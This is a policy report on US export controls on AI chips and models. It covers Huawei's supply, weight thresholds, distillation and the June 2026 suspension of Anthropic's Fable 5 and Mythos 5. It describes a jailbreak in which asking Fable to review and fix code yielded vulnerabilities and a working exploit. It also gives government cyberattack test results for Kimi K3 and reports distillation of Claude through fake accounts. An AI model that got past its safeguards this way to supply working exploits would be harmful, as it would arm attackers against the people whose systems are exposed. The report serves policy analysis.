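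That is easily fast enough for a commercial service. *Caching*, or reusing work from earlier requests, contributed a lot to the quick start because it covered most of the input. Flash is also the smaller and cheaper of DeepSeek's models. The figures don't include how many chips the system needed or what they cost, so we can't tell whether Huawei's chips are as economical as Nvidia's.

The statement is strong evidence that a Chinese lab can serve customers without Nvidia chips. It offers little evidence about training, and DeepSeek reportedly has no current plans to train on its 160,000 Ascends. But every Nvidia chip that DeepSeek no longer needs for serving customers can go to training. The Ascends would add about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, which is what Horinger has now.

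### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese developers have found many users in the United States despite the shortage. They often publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and adapt. The House committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

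Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks it would need six months to replace one of them. Both companies run the models themselves and have not paid the Chinese developers.

This is a gain in influence more than in income. The export controls may have contributed to it, because a lab without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its models and let customers run them on their own chips. In Smalley's article, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies makes the related argument that China promotes open models because American companies dominate at the frontier. But the committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international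 influence", so Chinese labs would probably have published many models anyway.

Chinese developers may still make money from their open models, since some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models that can compete with them.

### Compared with what?

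Whether Chinese companies have gained depends on what would have happened without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States had exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would have received more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The table compares this with a lower and a higher guess.

| What Nvidia might have sold to China in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
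|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H200s, the upper end of Beijing's reported quota | 200,000 | 0.2 times |
| Three million H200s | 3 million | 3.4 times |
| 26 percent of Nvidia's output, matching China's share of its revenue before the controls | 6 million | 6.8 times |

Beijing set its import quota of 200,000 chips after years of American restrictions, and for a chip that was no longer Nvidia's best. If the United States had never cut off supplies, Beijing would have had less reason to worry about depending on Nvidia. The American controls did Chinese developers little harm in 2026 if Beijing would have set the same quota without them, but an outcome between the second and third rows seems more likely. In that case, Chinese developers would have several times the computing power that Huawei can give them.

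Whether the controls have helped Huawei overall depends on which ones are counted. If the United States had allowed Nvidia's sales to China but kept its controls on equipment and memory, Huawei would clearly be worse off, since it would have the same weak supply chain and face a much stronger competitor. If there had been no controls, Huawei could have used TSMC's best factories and bought all the foreign memory it could afford. It would have had fewer captive customers but much better chips, and might well have been a stronger company.

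### How far ahead to look

Through 2028, Chinese developers lose on almost any reasonable estimate. Huawei's output could then grow quickly as Chinese memory makers expand. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least twice what the table's highest row would have given China in 2026. But Nvidia would also be selling far more by then. A quarter of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028 would already be about 25 million H100-equivalents.

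Huawei's best chance to catch up comes later. It plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's older machines, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030. China might have its own advanced lithography machines after that. If both work, and if developers have moved their software to Huawei in the meantime, Nvidia could find it hard to win back Chinese customers even if Washington lifted every control.

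How much a stronger Chinese chip industry matters depends on how fast AI develops. Someone who expects the most important advances before 2030 will care more about the present chip shortage than about Huawei's position in 2035. For someone who expects a long commercial rivalry, a strong Chinese chip industry could outweigh several years of slower progress at Chinese labs.

### Profit or capability

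Measured by sales, American chipmakers' losses and Chinese chipmakers' gains look about equal. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. At roughly $12,000 each, the price implied by China's H20 imports, those chips would have brought in about $6.4 billion. Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more chips, which would have brought in about $5.4 billion at $20,000 each, though that price is a guess for its newest chip and the older ones may cost less. The money matters far more to Huawei, since Nvidia earns $6.4 billion in about five days and has kept raising its research spending.

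China has lost much more AI capability than it has gained. Huawei's extra 270,000 chips have about as much computing power as 160,000 H100s, a small fraction of what Nvidia could have supplied in a year. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that AI capability is the right test because the controls are about AI and were never mainly about semiconductors. That is a fair reading of the security case, but BIS has also justified its policies by the commercial strength of American companies, and Huawei's growth is a real setback by that measure.

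China's loss of capability is clearer in its number of chips than in the quality of its best models, which may be only about five months behind American ones. The controls have done more to limit how widely Chinese labs can use their models than to stop them from building good ones.

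## Can model weights be controlled like chips?

Export licenses are much less effective for model weights than for chips. They can stop a law-abiding American company from selling a copy of its best model abroad, but they do little to prevent theft and nothing to stop Chinese companies from publishing strong models of their own. The only published rule on weights, from January 2025, also used a threshold that would have missed many of the best models of 2026.

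### Why copies are hard to stop

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive. Sending them over a fast 10-gigabit connection takes:

2.8 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

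Copying model weights is harder to detect than diverting chips. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly needed a warehouse and thousands of dummy servers to hide the diversion of real ones. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. BIS can check for missing servers by asking to see a random sample, but a similar check wouldn't reveal that weights had been copied, because the owner would still have them.

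A model's owner can also sell the use of it without handing over the weights. Most customers send questions over the internet, often through an *application programming interface* (API), which connects their software to the model, and get back only the answers.

Weights are useless without chips, though. Just holding Kimi K3's 2,800 gigabytes in memory would take 20 H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, and serving millions of people would take far more. The chip controls therefore limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. But a hacking group might need only one working copy, which three eight-chip servers can run.

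### The January 2025 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new category, 4E091. The category covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The bureau reasoned that weights from smaller training runs were already on servers around the world, so controlling them would achieve nothing.

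The rule worked as follows for a model above the threshold and better than any published one:

| What happens | License needed? |
|---|---|
| An American lab copies the weights to its own servers in Poland | No, if it meets BIS's security conditions |
| The lab sells a copy to a Polish bank | Yes, and BIS would presume denial |
| A French lab trains its model on Nvidia chips in Paris and sells a copy to a Brazilian company | Yes, and BIS would presume denial |
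| The Polish bank uses the model over the internet | No |
| The lab publishes the weights for anyone to download | No |

The French lab needed a license because BIS had written a foreign direct product rule for weights. If a developer abroad used controlled chips to train a model above the threshold, the weights fell under the EAR. This rule reached a step further than the one for chips, because it covered weights produced with chips that were themselves produced with American technology.

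BIS exempted most deemed exports. An American lab might otherwise have needed a license before a Chinese engineer on its own staff could work with the weights. BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies. If a cloud company helped the American subsidiary of, say, a Brazilian company train a model above the threshold, it had to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights to Brazil.

BIS also didn't want to control closed models that were worse than ones anyone could download, so it tied the threshold to the best published model. If training a model that good took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer were exempt. The exemption would have been hard to apply, because the number of operations needed falls as training methods improve. A company could classify its own model or ask BIS for a ruling.

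The rule's introduction and its detailed provisions were sometimes inconsistent. BIS wrote in one place that it would presume denial for every application, and in another that it would presume approval for the United States' 18 listed allies. The inconsistency could have affected a Brazilian company's branch in Germany, which would have had to apply because it didn't qualify for the allies' exemption.

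BIS never enforced any of this, and it deleted 4E091 in November 2026. It now tries to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, and has no special category for the resulting weights.

### Counting the operations

Researchers usually estimate a model's training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total.

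Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and learned from 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

This is a little under the threshold, and an estimate based on the hardware is similar. Nesov guessed that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, those chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Nesov had adjusted these figures to fit what Anthropic had just disclosed, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't independent evidence.

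Unlike TPP, the threshold ignored bit length. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could have done twice as many operations in the same time, which would have put the model over the threshold.

BIS also left unclear which computing belongs in the count. It included fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but excluded collecting and curating data. Developers now often have one model write training material for another, and producing this *synthetic data* can take a lot of computing. A developer could argue that this work was data collection, and BIS could answer that it was part of the training.

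*Distillation*, in which a developer uses a large trained model to teach a smaller one, causes a bigger problem. The smaller model can end up almost as capable with far fewer training operations. The rule seems to count only the smaller model's own training, so a developer could keep the large model at home and export the small one freely. Counting the large model's operations too would close this loophole, but anyone who had trained on another company's model would then need figures that the other company keeps secret.

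Under a separate allowance, a company could fine-tune a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or sometimes more, and keep the result private without a license. That was enough for most businesses.

### Would the threshold have caught the best models?

A control that covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would have missed many advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN.

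Anthropic didn't say which models were below the threshold. Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have been above it. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *my picture of the present in ai*, guesses that Mythos uses about 800 billion parameters at a time. Training it on 60 tokens for each of those parameters would take 2.3 × 10^26 operations. So 4E091 might have covered Anthropic's most powerful models but not the next most powerful ones.

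Even that may not last. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). BIS had defended its threshold by saying that more computing produces a better model "given a fixed model architecture", but developers kept improving their methods.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for laws on large AI developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The proposal doesn't look self-serving, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than most competitors and so expects the lower threshold to affect it more. But the proposal is for safety laws, and a lower threshold would be more burdensome in an export rule. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above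 10^25 by the end of 2028, more than twice as many as above 10^26. Many would be no better than models anyone can download, so BIS would have to rely heavily on its exemption for such models.

The best defense of counting operations is that a developer knows the number in advance and can plan around it. BIS called the count a proxy and said it would consider better measures. *Pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, is also available early, but it is also an imperfect proxy for capability. 机器之心 reports that it was almost identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. Testing the finished model would be more accurate, but a company couldn't be sure whether it needed a license until it had paid for the training.

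### Are weights speech?

A license requirement for sharing information invites a First Amendment challenge, and the government faced several over encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a license.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2 to 1 for Bernstein. The majority said that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials could not require a license to publish it unless the licensing process had firm deadlines, clear standards and proper court review. The ruling isn't binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

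Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The court chose a more lenient test because code also makes computers do things. Under that test, the government can regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

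These cases only weakly support protecting weights as speech. Unlike source code, weights are not written by people, and they are too numerous to read. Printing Kimi K3's at 5,000 numbers a page would take 560 million pages. Weights are more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel took no position. But researchers study and share weights to learn how models work, so a court might well give them some protection. The government could still win. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that object code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did.

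4E091 would probably have survived a court challenge because it exempted published weights. Bernstein and Junger wanted to address the public, whereas a company selling a secret copy to a bank does not. Oddly, a lab could give its weights to the whole world, including the Chinese army, but could not sell them to a bank in Warsaw. Without the exemption, though, the rule would have been much easier to attack in court.

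The free-speech objection is much stronger against a control on publishing weights, which BIS left open as a possibility. Such a control would closely resemble the one in *Bernstein*, especially because the Export Control Reform Act still blocks most court review. The government's best answer would be evidence that a particular model helps people build weapons.

### Models that China already publishes

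In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model whose training had taken more than 10^26 operations, and it considered the best ones weaker than the best closed models. They are still weaker, but they have become dangerous in their own right. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
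|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser engine that the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The evaluators tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers couldn't get the same results, but somebody who stole the weights could.

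Critics can fairly say that anyone can now download a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself, and no American license will change that. But the table also shows a large lead, which is worth protecting. It may not last long, since Zhipu's model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools after about five months. A perfect control on weights might therefore give software companies several months to fix the flaws that the new models find.

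### Guarding the weights instead

An export license requirement doesn't stop a hacker from stealing weights from a lab's servers. BIS knew this and required security measures from anyone abroad who received weights under the allies' exemption, though it delayed some of those requirements until January 2026. The rule put no similar duty on labs that kept their weights in the United States, where most of the best ones are.

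Security requirements would address theft more directly. For example, a lab can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying Kimi K3 would take 26 days instead of 37 minutes, which gives the lab a reasonable chance to notice the theft. Written answers are tiny compared with the weights, so the limit needn't slow customers down much if the lab sets it separately for each group of machines. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had adopted such controls.

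That doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and concludes that no lab could yet protect its weights from the most capable states. Labs seem to agree that they have more to do. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on protecting its weights and on alignment.

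Security rules have a drawback too, because researchers work more slowly when fewer of them can access the model. And since BIS regulates exports, Congress would probably have to pass a law before such rules could apply to weights that never leave the country. Still, the rules would protect a model from thieves in any country, and foreign governments would have little reason to object.

### Learning from a model's answers

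A competitor can also distill a model without the owner's permission, by training its own model on answers it gets through ordinary access. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so volume alone wouldn't identify an account as fake.

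Export law has no good way to stop a competitor from imitating a model by training on its answers. 4E091 covered only weights, and an imitator trains its own. An answer sent to Shanghai does cross a border, but most answers, such as a solved algebra problem, aren't controlled technology, even though millions of them together are valuable to a competitor. The Commerce Department could require licenses for using a model at all, as it did in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's models, but that shuts out honest foreign customers along with the imitators.

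Washington has mostly considered punishing companies after they copy American models. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information about the practice with American developers. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which would require the government to identify foreign companies that do this and allow it to sanction them.

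Putting such a company on the Entity List would add little if it already can't buy the best American chips. Zhipu was on the list and still released its model. Financial sanctions might hurt more, at least for companies with customers or investors abroad.

American developers can also make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and hiding the model's full reasoning. An imitator can't start copying a model until it is released, so even modest obstacles can lengthen the American lead. But strict identity checks would probably deter a small company in Jakarta more than a Chinese lab that can afford thousands of fake accounts.

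## What happened when the United States required licenses for two Anthropic models?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

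### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of Fable's release several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

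On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

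### What the order covered

The order was an is-informed letter, like the one that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one himself. He required a license to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026).

Lutnick included deemed exports, so the order applied to people inside the United States. It covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco unless they were permanent residents.

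Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries.

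The second ground concerns particular countries, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide ban that also covered Canadians and Japanese. The government could reasonably defend restricting anonymous users abroad, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account that looks Canadian. But that argument doesn't apply to Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knows.

The order's instructions were clear, but Lutnick didn't explain what was wrong with the models or what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

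Other developers had even less guidance. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but a developer can't look up that level the way a chip designer can look up a TPP limit. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on the Control List to publish technical limits for every developer.

### Why everyone lost access

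The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It already tried to block users located in adversary countries, but whether the order applied also depended on a user's citizenship and immigration status.

If an American, a Mexican citizen with a green card and a Mexican citizen on a work visa had all paid for Fable by credit card in Ohio, only the last would have needed a license. Even a passport check couldn't have distinguished the two Mexican citizens. The American might also have needed a license to use Fable on vacation in Rome, because the order's wording covered any foreign destination.

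The order was about foreigners, but in practice it required Anthropic to shut the models down. Anthropic had only a few hours to comply, and by its own account the product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. With several months, it might have built a system to check immigration papers.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the order. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

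Approving organizations by name solved the nationality problem, because Anthropic only had to check each customer against a list. It also meant that for four days the government allowed Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while still restricting the one with more. This made some sense, since officials knew who would be using Mythos.

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls completely on June 30, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access then changed as follows:

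| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | General public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US institutions |
| From July 1 | General public worldwide, with a stricter filter | Approved US institutions, with talks about more partners at home and abroad |

Anthropic trained the new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says the filter does so more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It isn't clear which of these changes persuaded officials to lift the controls. After Lutnick withdrew them, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on who else could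 have Mythos.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government's case starts with Fable and Mythos sharing one underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the safeguards, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

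Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

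These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong commercial reason to play down Amazon's report. But some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

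BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, but Anthropic is the only public source for their view.

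Semafor reports that the government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Another report said that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press notes that this report rests on a single source. Concern about China fits the letter's legal ground about foreign military intelligence much better than Amazon's report does, but it doesn't explain why Fable had to be withdrawn or why cutting off the suspect partners wouldn't have been enough.

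Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But a week later, President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). These events don't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, but without published criteria the department can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

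The jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence. A short pause could still have been sensible on June 12, because officials had known about the jailbreak for less than a day and a cyberattack can't be undone. The case for a pause got weaker each day Anthropic's staff spent reviewing the evidence with officials, and the restrictions on Fable lasted two and a half weeks. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so.

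### Is using a model an export?

People who use Fable receive its answers but not the model itself. The Commerce Department still treated their access as a "release" of controlled technology, a theory Mayer Brown calls novel. The theory went against BIS opinions on remote use that date back to 2009 and were still on the bureau's website.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away its technology, because competitors can distill the model from its answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though programmers can, with a lot of effort, work back from it to something like the source code.

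Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore need a license. This could justify controls on certain answers, but Fable transfers no hacking technology when it edits a contract for a Canadian user. Rozenshtein argues that to block every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

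The legal theory is strongest for Anthropic employees who handle the model weights directly. Even for them, the order was stricter than the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted most deemed exports of weights. The Trump administration had abandoned that rule as too burdensome.

Commerce may also have skipped the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether it had followed that process. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't need the same interagency review as license applications. That may be true of the EAR ground, but it doesn't answer the members' question about the Act. When BIS acted against rented chips in November, it set conditions on shipping the chips and did not claim that using them was an export.

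### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to set the order aside. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). This is one of the few arguments a company can still make in court against an export control.

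Legion dropped the case after access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That question was left open when the suit ended. A short-lived order is hard to challenge in court because the government can lift it before a judge rules and then use the same power again.

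### Who bore the cost?

Americans and allies bore most of the harm. Anthropic lost its best public product three days after launching it, while OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). "Existential" is probably too strong, because Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Users also still face a small inconvenience, because the new filter blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

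The order affected foreign adversaries less, because Anthropic was already trying to keep them out. It would have stopped any using fake accounts, but only until July 1.

Customers in allied countries lost the models without notice and usually had no right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that buying through a big cloud company didn't protect them, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the order shut out one of the organizations best placed to judge whether the jailbreak mattered.

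The approved list of June 26 contained only US institutions, so allied companies and governments had to wait longer than American ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI if Washington can cut them off at will.

### Can other countries rely on American models?

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that other countries can't rely completely on American models. They say access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defense, and that the United States showed in June 2026 that it can withdraw this access within days, even from allies. China could do the same with its companies' future models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI.

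They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo. But a country that trains a leading AI model has to do it again soon afterwards, at a cost that has been growing two to three and a half times a year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think most countries should give up on training frontier models and aim for things they can afford:

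| Goal | What a country would pay for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep essential services running | Domestic data centers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control its data | Laws, and officials with the power to audit AI systems | Modest |
| Serve its own languages and needs | Further training of open-weight models | Under $10 million per model |
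| Judge and operate models | Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

They also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly practicing the switch to a backup. They say governments should store the backup's weights themselves, because a download site can close as suddenly as an online service. Governments should also negotiate with Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

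Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that nobody needs to worry about depending on American companies because controls on models will fail, as the controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls can fail slowly, and that a country locked out for a year could suffer real harm in the meantime. Another objection is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, which would make an older model good enough. They would welcome that but wouldn't plan on it, because the best public models improved almost sixfold on one British test in 18 months.

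Woodward and Rogoyski think governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, though critics could also call the June 2026 license requirement a one-off, since access came back within weeks. Events since then partly support Woodward and Rogoyski. On the day Lutnick approved the Mythos list, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler later said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's June executive order, which sets up a supposedly voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

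Their plan also has weaknesses. In practice, a second supplier from a different producer country would be Chinese, and many allied governments would not want a Chinese supplier involved in their critical systems. The best open-weight backups are Chinese too, and in July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on them. Storing the weights protects a country only if it also has the hardware to run them, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Those chips are usually American designs, so a data center in the United Arab Emirates would probably need a US license for them, and its backup would still depend on the US licensing it was meant to avoid. Britain or Japan would have less trouble, because BIS lets most AI chips go there without a license.

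### What allied governments did afterwards

France's president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. European officials also expressed frustration at depending on decisions in Washington. But practical cooperation continued despite the order, and Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their joint tests of Kimi K3 on July 23.

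Britain is already doing much of what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model for release in late 2026. Both plans began before the order, and neither aims to match American companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws at least 25 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy a guarantee that Washington will keep the models available.
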